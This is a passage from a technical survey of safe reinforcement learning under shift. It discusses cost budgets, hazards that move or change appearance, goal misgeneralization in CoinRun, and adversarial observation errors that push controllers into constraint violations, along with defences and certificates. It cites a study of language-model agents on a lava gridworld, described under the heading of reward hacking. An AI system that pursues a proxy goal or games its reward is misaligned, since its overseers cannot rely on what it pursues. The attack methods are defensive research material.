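Both targets are clinical, and neither is the cost budget the algorithms trained with. Kwon and colleagues checked that the risk index rises with accumulated cost, so a higher index is good evidence of a higher J_C. However, the table doesn't give the overshoot in cost units.

The averages also hide variation across training runs and patient groups. CPO's risk index on unseen patients was 5.72 with a reported spread of 1.02, so some of its training runs may have met the target, while the spread for FOCOPS was only 0.20. Subtracting the improvements that Kwon and colleagues report for a shield (discussed in a later section) gives a breakdown by diabetes type. Without the shield, CPO appears to have narrowly met both targets for patients with pumps (about 81% and 4.9 for each diabetes type) and clearly missed them for patients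 without pumps (75% and 6.4). These figures are approximate, since they don't average exactly to those in the table.

A third issue is that the test changes both the patient and the episode length. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven. Both measures are averages over time, so a longer episode doesn't automatically raise them as it would a sum of costs. But a week gives the policy more time to drift into unfamiliar states. Comparing seven-day episodes on the training patient with seven-day episodes on the other patients would separate the two shifts.

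Training on one patient per group is also an unusually hard test. Kwon and colleagues chose it to represent settings where patient data are scarce, but a designer with fifty virtual patients would presumably use them all. On the other hand, the simulator blocks insulin doses and makes the patient eat when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. All the figures in the table include this protection, so the policies might do worse without it.

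### What the benchmark suites can vary

Which shifts researchers study depends partly on which ones their software makes easy.

The Real-World RL suite, which Mankowitz and colleagues used, is built to let researchers change the dynamics of a task. They can lengthen the pole, make it heavier, add friction to the cart's track or change the length of the walker's torso, each by a chosen amount. A separate setting between 0 and 1, the safety coefficient, controls how easy the constraint is to break. The constraints in these experiments concern the body's own motion, such as the speed of its joints, so the results provide little evidence about robots that have to avoid obstacles.

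In Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, robots drive to goals, push objects and press buttons while avoiding hazards, or run under a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark for this kind of safe control. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is designed around budgets for expected cumulative cost, with a standard limit of 25 per episode. This design suits a CMDP, and researchers can easily switch the robot or the task. To change friction or mass, however, they generally have to edit the physical model themselves, and the results then depend on the values they choose.

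CRAX includes several of these tasks, adds new ones and runs them on graphics processors. At its peak it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues completed their whole evaluation in two weeks on one processor and estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety Gymnasium. This speed makes it practical to train with ten or twenty seeds.

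Each CRAX task has three levels, which differ mainly in one parameter:

- the number or type of hazards (from 4 to 10 for a robot arm), or the largest gap between them on a path (from 6 metres down to 2);
- the space available, such as the size of an arena or the height of a low ceiling;
- the speed of a moving goal;
- the rule itself, such as the speed limit or the number of feet that must stay off the ground.

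None of these is a mass, a friction coefficient or a motor strength, but some would make good shift tests. For example, the humanoid robot's speed limit falls from 1.41 metres per second at level 1 to 0.71 at level 3, which changes only the cost function. A frozen policy that runs just under the first limit would almost constantly exceed the second. But Tomilin and colleagues train and test at the same level in their main comparison. When they move a policy to a harder level, they continue training it there, so those experiments don't test zero-shot transfer.

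They also found that on two of the eight tasks at level 1, an algorithm that ignores cost ends up within budget. The constraint doesn't bind on those tasks, so a policy that stays within budget may have learned nothing about safety. A shift test that uses them should set a lower budget.

A more basic limitation of all three suites is that they can vary only what their simulators already represent. If a simulator leaves out play in the gears, no setting of its parameters will show how that play affects the cost.

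### Budgets that were not in the training data

The budget can also change while the robot and its surroundings stay the same, and the usual remedy is to retrain. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost adapted to the budget on every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

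Some newer methods take the budget as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. One such method, the constrained decision transformer, is a network trained on recorded episodes. It predicts the next action from the recent states and actions, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. Experiments are needed to determine whether it stays within a budget that did not occur in the recordings.

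In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) tested policies on nine simulated driving and flying tasks. Each task had three constraints: one on collisions or leaving the permitted area, one on moving too fast and one on moving too slowly. They measured the highest ratio of cost to budget among the three constraints, so a value above 1 is a violation. They tightened some budgets and loosened others, by at most about 5% on average, and ran the policies without further training.

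The decision transformer, extended to several constraints, had an average ratio of 1.85 and violated a constraint on all nine tasks. It also earned the highest average reward, 85.2 out of 100. CORMA, the method proposed by Ni and colleagues, trains a separate network for each constraint to predict how much reward is achievable within that constraint's budget, then combines the predictions into one target. Its average ratio was 0.97, with no violation on any task, and its average reward was 82.4. Ni and colleagues also tested larger changes of up to 15% on one task, in which a drone flies in a circle. CORMA stayed within all three budgets, while the other methods' violations grew.

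The new budgets account for only part of that 1.85. On the eight tasks for which Ni and colleagues report both results, the decision transformer averaged 1.44 with budgets from its training data and 1.89 with the new ones. If its behaviour had stayed the same, even a 9% cut in every budget would have raised the ratio only to about 1.58. So the network probably behaved differently when it received an unfamiliar combination, though most of the violation was already present with the training-data budgets.

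CORMA's ratio on the same eight tasks rose from about 0.94 to 0.97, halving an already small margin. Its results for individual combinations of budgets that did occur in the training data are less favourable than these averages. Ni and colleagues tested five combinations on each of three tasks, and CORMA exceeded a budget in four of the fifteen cases, by between 1% and 9%. Two of the four were on a task in which a car drives in a circle, where CORMA's ratio of 0.97 in the main results looks safe.

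## What happens when hazards move or look different?

Suppose the warehouse robot always trains on the same floor plan, with a stack of crates on the left side of the main aisle. Two rules would protect the crates: "steer away from crates" and "keep to the right". Both rules produce the same movements on this floor plan, so they have the same expected reward and cost. Training can't favour either, and the network may learn whichever is easier. If someone moves the crates to the right, a robot that learned to steer away from crates will go around them, but one that learned to keep to the right will hit them.

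The robot can also fail because it doesn't recognize the hazard. If it learned to steer away from brown crates and the new site uses blue ones, the blue crates may not trigger its avoidance rule, even if the rule itself is sound.

Simple tests can distinguish a policy that has learned a fixed route from one that fails to recognize a hazard when its appearance changes. Moving the hazard without changing its appearance exposes the fixed-route policy. Repainting it in place does not, because the policy can follow the same route without recognizing the hazard. If the hazard is removed, the fixed-route policy still makes the detour.

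### The lava bridge

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes an early test of this kind. An agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. The bridge over the lava is always in the same place during training, but is one cell higher or lower in the test. The agent receives the whole grid as a matrix of numbers, so its input includes the lava's new position.

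Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, compared with a best possible return of about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Both behaviours lower the return, so we can't tell from these averages how often the agents fell in.

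The networks had a separate input for each cell, so they could learn to recognize lava in a cell only if that cell had contained lava during training. This makes the two failures hard to tell apart here.

Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would pass. One senses the lava and reacts to it. The other follows a fixed route that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout, which works if the lava moves by less than that distance. They deliberately used a single training layout, because an agent trained on many layouts would already be familiar with variations like a shifted bridge. The problem is therefore easier for a designer who can vary the layout during training.

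In some versions of the task, a trained policy cannot react to moved hazards because it does not observe them. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent observes only its own coordinates. A frozen policy with that input chooses actions in each cell the same way wherever the lava is, so any avoidance of moved lava must come from the shield.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the task to four language models from 2025. They hadn't trained the models on the task or explained its rules, so the models had no memorized route. The models' average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, though the episodes were shorter than in the original. In one episode, GPT-5-mini knew that the lava was dangerous but moved up from directly below a lava cell because it had misjudged the position of the gap. An agent can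 recognize a hazard and try to avoid it, but still fail because it gets the location wrong. Smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the task learned to solve it.

### A thousand layouts

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether training on more layouts would help an agent avoid lava in new ones. Each layout was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, it still stepped on lava in some layouts it had never seen. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava rather than running out of time.

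Two modifications helped. In one, Kenton and colleagues trained an ensemble of nine networks independently and averaged their estimates. In one example, an agent using a single network would have walked into the lava, but an agent using the average avoided it. The other modification added a blocker, a separate classifier trained to predict whether an action leads straight into lava. If the blocker rejects the preferred action, the agent tries the next best, and if it rejects them all, the episode ends. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than the plain DQN, possibly because false alarms stopped it too often. That trade-off is reasonable where falling into lava is much worse than failing to reach the goal.

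The ensembles didn't help much in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps through generated levels to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained agents on 10 to 200 levels. Combining five agents by averaging or voting did not significantly reduce the number of falls on new levels.

Their explanation is that more time passes between the mistake and the harm in CoinRun. In the grid, the agent steps directly into the lava, but in CoinRun it jumps, can't change course in mid-air, and lands in the lava a few steps later. A heavy robot that brakes too late has the same problem. A blocker that recognizes only the last action before a catastrophe would also act too late.

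Disagreement among the five agents about the value of a state helped predict a fall, so it could serve as a signal to call a human. But it helped most one step before the fall, when the agent was already in the air. It helped less ten steps before, and less for agents trained on more levels.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity affects rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues something other than what earned reward in training.

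The obstacles in these levels varied throughout training, but the coin stayed in the same position. The agents learned a general way to get past obstacles, but learned only which direction to go to find the coin. So what agents learn about a feature may depend on whether it varies in training, rather than on whether it is a reward or a hazard.

A raw success rate can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% because the coin often lies on the way. Tests with moved hazards need a similar baseline, which is how often a policy that can't see the hazard would hit it. If the hazard has moved off the usual route, even that policy will look safe.

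Langosco and colleagues also tested changes in appearance. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. An agent that identifies hazards mainly by colour could miss one that has been repainted.

The CoinRun agent's policy and its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest values to states next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy ran through it and kept going all 114 times. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms train a similar critic to estimate cost. If this result carries over, the cost critic and the policy may both be wrong about a moved hazard in different ways.

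### Obstacles that start to move

Wibowo and colleagues ran experiments in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, where the agent sees only the area around it. In one experiment, the obstacles begin to move one cell per step after 250 episodes. In another, the obstacles stay still, but after 250 episodes the agent starts from the right edge of the grid instead of the bottom. In both, the agent keeps learning for another 150 episodes after the change.

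| Algorithm | Success before the change | Success after obstacles start moving | Success after the start moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 95.8% | 80.4% | 55.3% |
| A2C | 81.3% | 58.5% | 72.4% |
| PPO | 73.4% | 45.8% | 59.3% |

(Each figure is a mean over five runs. The "after" columns cover all 150 episodes.)

DQN's success rate recovered to 91.2% by the end of the run with moving obstacles, while A2C and PPO ended at 43.6% and 40.4%, below their averages over the period. DQN's drop is larger than the table suggests, because it was still improving when the change came. Judging by its averages over the whole run, it would have succeeded in about 99% of the later episodes if nothing had changed.

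The last column is better evidence that policies learn routes. DQN, the best of the three before the change, lost the most performance even though neither the obstacles nor the target had moved. An agent with a limited view has to learn roughly where to go before it can see the target, and a route learned from the bottom edge helps little from the right edge.

These success rates don't measure collisions, because an agent that bumps into an obstacle stays where it is and can still succeed. They also mix the initial failure with the relearning that followed, so a frozen policy might do worse.

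### New colours and new roads

For changes in appearance, Wibowo and colleagues draw on RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark of policies that work from camera images. In its simulated driving task, a policy trained with a method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in its training conditions. Under mildly different weather and lighting its return was 98, but on new road layouts it was 3.3. That policy could cope with a changed appearance and not with a changed layout. (The new roads included roundabouts and tunnels, which may need new driving skills as well as a rule for avoiding things.)

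Other policies failed when only the appearance of the scene changed. In a robot-hand task from the RL-ViGen benchmark, a method called VRL3 succeeded about 90% of the time in training but never after the colours of the objects and background changed. Another method, PIE-G, still succeeded at least 60% of the time after the same changes, down from 86%, but its success rate fell to 16% when the camera moved a long way. RL-ViGen measures reward and success, so these results show how recognition can fail but not how much the cost would rise.

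*VLSA* (Hu et al., 2025) tested robots controlled by vision-language-action models on tabletop tasks from a standard benchmark, with obstacles added. A leading model, π0.5, completed only 17 to 19% of episodes without a collision, and another, OpenVLA-OFT, only 6 to 15%. Adding a layer that corrects the model's actions near obstacles raised the collision-free share to between 69 and 78%. The models had learned by imitation on tasks without such obstacles, so these results show the effect of leaving avoidance out of training rather than the failure of a learned rule.

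In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations with varied layouts, lighting and textures, and fine-tuned eight models on data of this kind. Their tests included familiar stationary obstacles, moving obstacles, and stationary obstacles with shapes that never appeared in training. More varied training produced safer movements, but the models still often failed to complete their tasks.

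### Hidden hazards and larger hazards

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test of how agents handle moved hazards under a cost budget. They argue that many tests of generalization are too easy. For example, if goals are on the black squares of a chessboard in training and on the white squares in testing, the agent can interpolate between routes it already knows. They therefore trained agents with hazards and goals concentrated near the centre of the map, where the agent starts, and tested them with both concentrated near the edges.

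The agents couldn't see the hazards. In the grid version, 25 of the 81 cells could be hazards, and an agent discovered one only by stepping on it and incurring a cost. The policy's parameters stayed fixed, but the policy received a record of the agent's previous steps and episodes as input. With Moeini and colleagues' training method, the cost fell as the record grew, and nearly all episodes stayed within the specified budget. With a rival method that imitates the learning process of a standard safe algorithm, the cost did not fall in the simulated robot tasks with hidden hazards.

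Training on many layouts taught the policy to locate hazards even in places where it hadn't encountered them before. But this approach suits only hazards that a robot can touch a few times without serious harm.

A hazard can also grow without moving. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that the cost in a constraint is typically a collision indicator, which is zero whether the robot passes an obstacle by one centimetre or one metre. A policy that satisfies the constraint with obstacles of the training size is therefore not guaranteed to clear larger ones. A cost that increases as the robot gets closer would encourage the policy to keep some distance.

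### How varied do the training layouts have to be?

Training on many layouts can be enough for agents to generalize to new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents learn to play all CoinRun levels almost perfectly if they train on enough of them. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents trained on 10,000 grids generalized perfectly across similar ones.

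But more layouts help only if they break the link between the hazard's position and whatever else could predict it. In the replication of the coin experiment, the agent trained on 100,000 different levels and still ran past the coin, because the coin was on the right in all of them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for that corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

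An agent may need much more varied training to learn a constraint than to learn a reward. An agent that misses the coin in 2% of levels loses reward in those levels, so training tends to correct it. Training doesn't correct rare violations this way if costs stay within the budget, because the budget applies only to the average, as with the crowded loading bay. If a robot incurs a cost of 20 from hitting moved crates in 2% of training episodes and no cost in the rest, its expected cost is 0.4, so with a budget of 1 it can go on hitting them.

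More generally, if a fraction f of training episodes have moved hazards, a policy that meets the budget d overall has an expected cost of at most d/f in those episodes. With d = 1, that limit is 50 for f = 2% and 4 for f = 25%. A designer could set a separate budget for episodes with moved hazards to keep their expected cost lower. None of the experiments above varied the share of moved hazards under a cost budget, so it is unclear how often policies in practice meet the overall budget but exceed it in those episodes.

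### Does it help to observe hazards relative to the agent?

If the robot observes "crate two metres ahead" instead of a map of the whole warehouse, a crate in a new place can produce an input that already appeared in training. This removes the difficulty in the lava task, where each cell had its own input. Designers should probably provide such observations when they can.

Centring the view on the agent doesn't solve the whole problem. The agents in Wibowo and colleagues' grid had such a view, and all three algorithms still did worse when the obstacles began to move. One snapshot of nearby obstacles shows where they are but not which way they are moving, so the agent would need several snapshots or a measurement of velocity. The same agents also did worse from a new starting edge, which suggests that they had learned routes anyway. If the crates are always next to a particular wall, a robot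 that can see the wall can still use it as a cue.

Relative observations also depend on a sensor or detector that can find the hazard and measure its distance. A range sensor will register a blue crate as readily as a brown one, but a camera-based detector trained only on brown crates may miss blue ones.

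## What happens when the policy's observations are slightly wrong?

A robot that detects every crate can still misjudge its distance from a crate, or its own speed. Suppose the warehouse has a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, each step above the limit counts as one violation, and the robot has learned to hold its measured speed at 1.48. If the speed sensor reads 0.05 too low, the real speed is 1.53 and the robot breaks the limit in every step. It also delivers its parcels about 3% faster, so its reward goes up. If the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the robot drives at 1.43, gets slightly less reward and never breaks the limit. If the error is random and changes ten times a second, a heavy robot can't change speed quickly enough to follow it, and the real speed stays near 1.48.

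The dynamics p are the same in all of these cases, and a later section covers disturbances to the dynamics and the actions. Liu and colleagues describe the error as a function ν, which replaces the true state s with an observation ν(s) at most ε away from it. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. They write the resulting behaviour as π∘ν and its expected cost as J_C(π∘ν,p). In their experiments, ε limits the error in each number in the observation separately, so every number can be wrong by up to ε at once.

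### Errors that raise the reward

An obvious way to test a policy's safety is to look for the displacement of its observations that raises its expected cost the most. Liu and colleagues also tried the displacement that raises its reward the most, which can make the policy unsafe too. When a policy π acts on observations displaced by ν, the result is itself a policy, π∘ν, because it assigns action probabilities to every true state. If π is the best permitted policy and π∘ν earns more, then π∘ν is a "tempting" policy, meaning one that earns more than any permitted policy and therefore must break the constraint.

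The argument requires π to be exactly optimal and ε to be large enough for some displacement to raise the reward. Trained policies are only roughly optimal, so Liu and colleagues tested the argument on simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast down a corridor and incurs a cost when it leaves the corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The cost budget was 5 per episode. The table gives the average cost of policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no protection against wrong observations.

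| Task | ε | Correct observations | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise cost | Errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

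Every policy stayed within its constraint budget when its observations were correct. Random observation errors caused violations on four of the six tasks, and deliberately chosen errors caused them on all six.

On Car-Run, both kinds of chosen error raised the reward from 561 to 625. The reward is mostly the distance covered, so the car was going about 11% faster. A cost of 184 in an episode of 200 steps suggests it was speeding almost all the time. Without these errors, the policy used hardly any of its cost budget of 5. When cost depends on a threshold, a policy that stays just below the threshold has a cost of nearly zero, but a small change in its behavior can take it over at every step. Unused budget is therefore a poor measure of how much error a policy can tolerate.

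The tempting-policy argument doesn't explain every row. The errors chosen to raise the reward lowered it from 447 to 296 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on Drone-Circle, yet the cost still went over budget. The search for these errors relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which can be inaccurate and assumes that the observations will be correct from the next step on.

Errors chosen to lower the reward had the opposite effect on safety. On the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried them, these errors cut the reward by roughly 12% to 60%, but the average cost never rose above 1.2. Robustness tests for ordinary reinforcement learning use the errors that hurt reward the most, so a policy could do reasonably well in such a test and still break its constraint when an error makes it faster. An operator who monitors only task performance would also miss the problem on Car-Run, where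 performance improved.

### Training with wrong observations

The simplest defence is to add random errors to the observations during training. On Car-Run, this reduced the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under chosen errors stayed at 184. Random errors across many observed values rarely line up in the one direction that makes the car speed, so the policy sees few such cases in training.

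Liu and colleagues therefore trained policies on the chosen errors themselves. They solve

maximize J_R(π∘ν,p) over policies π, subject to J_C(π∘ν,p) ≤ d for every ν within ε

The algorithm trains the policy against observation errors chosen to raise cost. It collects episodes in which the policy sees displaced observations, updates the policy and the multiplier as usual, and then recomputes the displacement for the new policy. It increases the error size ε gradually because large errors at the start would stop the policy from exploring.

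| Task | Reward, ordinary policy | Reward, defended policy | Defended policy's cost, errors chosen to raise cost | Defended policy's cost, errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

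(Both reward columns are for correct observations.)

Car-Run is the best case, with almost no cost under either kind of error and a 10% loss of reward. Drone-Circle lost 56% of its reward. Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how likely the errors are, because the robot receives less reward in every episode, even when its sensors work perfectly.

In theory, a policy that stays within budget under the highest-cost observation error within ε also does so under every other error within ε. In the last column, however, errors chosen to raise reward pushed the cost above the budget of 5 on five of the six tasks, so training had not found the highest-cost errors. The costs were still much lower than the ordinary policy's. Training against reward-raising errors instead left fewer tasks over budget.

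Much of the protection on Car-Run may come from driving more slowly. The defended car earned a reward of 553 under errors chosen to raise cost, just below the 561 that the ordinary car earned with correct observations. It seems to have learned to drive far enough below the speed limit that even its worst misreading wouldn't put it over. Policies trained with two other algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO, also drove more slowly than the ordinary policy and violated the constraint much less. FOCOPS earned a reward of 509 with correct observations, and its cost rose to 27 under errors chosen to raise cost. CVPO earned 530, and its cost rose to 23. But FOCOPS was about as slow as the defended policy, whose cost stayed at zero, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

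### A bound for smooth policies

A displaced observation can do harm only by changing the policy's actions. Suppose that moving the observation by a distance x changes the action probabilities by at most Lx in total variation. L then measures how abruptly the policy reacts, and a smaller L means a smoother policy. For a policy that meets its budget with correct observations, Liu and colleagues prove that

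J_C(π∘ν,p) ≤ d + 2Lε·c_max · [1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²] · [p_max + γ/(1−γ)]

where p_max is the highest probability, from any state and with any action, of entering a costly state in the next step. The added term vanishes if there is no error (ε = 0) or if the policy ignores its observations altogether (L = 0).

For γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and p_max = 0.1, the bound allows an error that changes the action probabilities by at most 0.001 to add 27.7 units of cost, out of a possible 100. At 0.01 it allows 983 units, which is useless because it exceeds the possible total. The overlap argument from the section on dynamics gives a tighter limit. Runs with and without the observation error take the same action in each step with probability at least 1 − Lε, and they incur the same costs until their actions first differ. Summing over the steps gives at most 9.1 extra units for Lε = 0.001 and 50.3 for Lε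 = 0.01.

The main recommendation is to make the policy smooth, but it can only be so smooth, because a robot near a shelf has to brake hard in response to a small change in distance. L may also not exist if the policy outputs a single exact action, because any change to that action, however slight, counts as a total variation of 1.

Liu and colleagues also cite p_max as a reason to keep a safe distance from costly states. The advice is sensible, but experiments such as Car-Run support it better than the formula does. With γ = 0.99, the formula adds p_max to 99, so reducing p_max from 1 to 0 lowers the extra cost by only 1%.

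### Errors that build up over time

A real sensor that reads low now will probably still read low a tenth of a second later. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that are correlated in this way. It limits how much the error can change from one step to the next, and this limit grows during the episode in proportion to the size of past errors.

Their defence replaces the usual estimate of future cost with a pessimistic one. For each state, the algorithm computes which actions the policy could take if its observation were anywhere within ε. It then assumes that the policy will take the most costly of these actions in every future step:

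Q(s,a) = E[ c(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

where a′ ranges over those possible actions in the next state s′. Training keeps this pessimistic cost within the budget, so it doesn't need to simulate particular errors to estimate it. Two further constraints make the sequence of rewards less predictable, which is meant to stop an attacker from learning its pattern.

Xu and colleagues tested four tasks with a simulated ball and car. With correlated errors on Ball-Run, the average cost was 241.5 for the ordinary policy, 29.3 for an older defence that trains the policy against errors chosen to raise cost, and 1.6 for TCRL. On Ball-Circle, the three costs were 75.4, 25.3 and 3.8. On the two car tasks, the older defence's costs were already low, at 2.8 and 0.4, and TCRL's were only slightly lower, at 2.4 and 0.2. When the errors were chosen to raise cost and didn't have to be correlated, TCRL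 did worse than the older defence on all four tasks (15.6 against 8.6 on Ball-Circle, for example).

The older defence did worse against correlated errors on the ball tasks, probably again because the search for the most costly errors falls short. Correlation restricts which errors are allowed, so a perfect search without that restriction would find errors at least as costly. The same problem may make TCRL look better than it is. The correlated errors were meant to raise cost and lower reward, but TCRL's reward on Car-Run rose from 760 to 900 under them, so a better search might find more harmful errors.

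Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. Without the pessimistic cost estimate, the cost on Ball-Run rose from 1.6 to 27.6. Without the reward constraints, it rose only to 2.7, and on two of the other tasks it fell to zero, though the reward also fell. The cost estimate is therefore the useful part for a designer worried about faulty sensors, since sensor faults don't adapt to the robot's rewards.

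### Do the defences hold up in other tests?

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. They treated the policies' internals as hidden and used recorded runs to choose the observation errors. The results were mixed, although this approach might be expected to make the defences look better.

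On Car-Circle at ε = 0.1, the ordinary policy's average cost was 96.8. Policies trained with random or chosen errors still had costs between 65 and 72. On Drone-Run, the same kinds of training raised the cost from the ordinary policy's 65.6 to between 108 and 259. The size of the errors may partly explain these results. In their published settings, Liu and colleagues trained with ε up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. If the released policies used those settings, Fan and colleagues' errors were two to four times as large as the largest in training. Even so, a designer rarely knows the largest possible error in advance, so it is risky to rely on a defence that can raise costs when errors exceed its training range.

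Another family of defences did better. These methods make the policy smoother directly, by penalizing it during training for acting differently on a displaced observation than on the correct one. The best version cut the cost on Car-Circle from 96.8 to 0.8 and on Drone-Run from 65.6 to zero. However, its reward on Drone-Run with correct observations was 553, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary policy.

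Liu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about this family. On Car-Circle, the same version had an average cost of 91 under errors half as large, and on some tasks this kind of training produced policies that earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues averaged over five training runs and could use the policies' internals to choose errors, whereas Fan and colleagues tested one policy for each task and defence. Each defence did well in one test and poorly in the other, so this evidence doesn't show that either is reliable.

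Slower driving also helped when the internals were hidden. On Car-Run, policies trained with FOCOPS earned rewards between 721 and 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary policy. Their costs were zero for ε up to 0.1 and between 29 and 68 at ε = 0.2, where the ordinary policy's cost was 257.

### Certificates

A policy can pass any of these tests simply because the search missed the worst error. A certificate is a proof that no error within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm.

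Most existing certificates concern reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend them to a measure that penalizes variable returns. They deliberately add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy sees it. If a sensor error then shifts the observation by ε, the policy's input comes from a slightly shifted bell curve, which largely overlaps the original one. The total variation distance between the two curves is

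2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.05 this is about 0.08. Li and colleagues calculate the worst performance consistent with a difference of that size, using simulated episodes and allowing for sampling error.

The same idea could bound the rise in expected cost. If only the first observation is wrong, the expected cost of an episode can rise by at most the total variation distance times the highest possible episode cost. With a distance of 0.08 and an episode of 200 steps that each cost at most 1, the bound is 0.08 × 200 = 16 units. To guarantee a rise of at most 5, σ would have to be about 16 times ε, and a policy that sees such noisy observations may not be able to do its task. With a more refined calculation, less noise might be enough.

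The restriction to the first observation is a serious limitation. Li and colleagues set a single limit for the total error over an episode, and in their derivation they assume that all of it occurs at the start, on the grounds that an early error affects everything that follows. But a miscalibrated speed sensor is wrong at every step, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) examines whether any sequence of observation errors, each no larger than ε, could bring the system into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. If none can, and only unsafe states have a cost, then the cost over those steps is zero. This requirement is stricter than a budget on expected cost, which tolerates some unsafe steps, so a policy could satisfy its budget and still fail the requirement.

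Li and colleagues also improved their certificates by training policies to avoid variable returns. Moderate caution raised the guaranteed performance, but extreme caution lowered it. In one of their examples, a machine wears out, and a repair costs 2 if done early and 5 after a breakdown. A cautious policy repairs the machine at a lower level of wear, so it still acts in time if the wear sensor reads a little low. An extremely cautious policy repairs the machine so often that the repairs cost more than they save.

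### Do real sensors fail like this?

A worst-case error depends on the policy and can change direction at every step to do the most harm. Real sensor errors are not chosen to cause harm, so the constraint cost under worst-case errors is better read as an upper limit on what errors of that size can do, provided the search for them is good enough. Random errors are too mild a test because they partly cancel out over time. Most real faults probably fall between these two extremes.

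Some sensor errors may be close to the worst case, though. A speed sensor that always reads low pushes the robot in the harmful direction at every step, even though its error wasn't designed to exploit the policy. The worst-case errors in Car-Run may do little more than this, although Liu and colleagues don't report which readings were changed. But the worst-case errors can shift every number in the observation at once, while a single faulty sensor affects only a few.

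The limit ε also describes sensor quality only crudely. It applies equally to position, speed and angle, although a real robot may measure one far more accurately than the others. A designer could set a separate limit for each sensor based on its specifications, which might make the defended policy less cautious. A blocked camera or a delayed reading can produce errors much larger than any reasonable ε, and training with small errors does not guarantee protection against them.

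Average cost can stay within budget even when rare faults cause severe violations, just as it can with rarely moved crates. If 1% of Car-Run episodes had a fault as harmful as the worst case and the rest had none, the ordinary policy's expected cost would be 0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 184, or about 2.0. That is within the budget of 5, even though the car would be speeding almost constantly in 1% of episodes.

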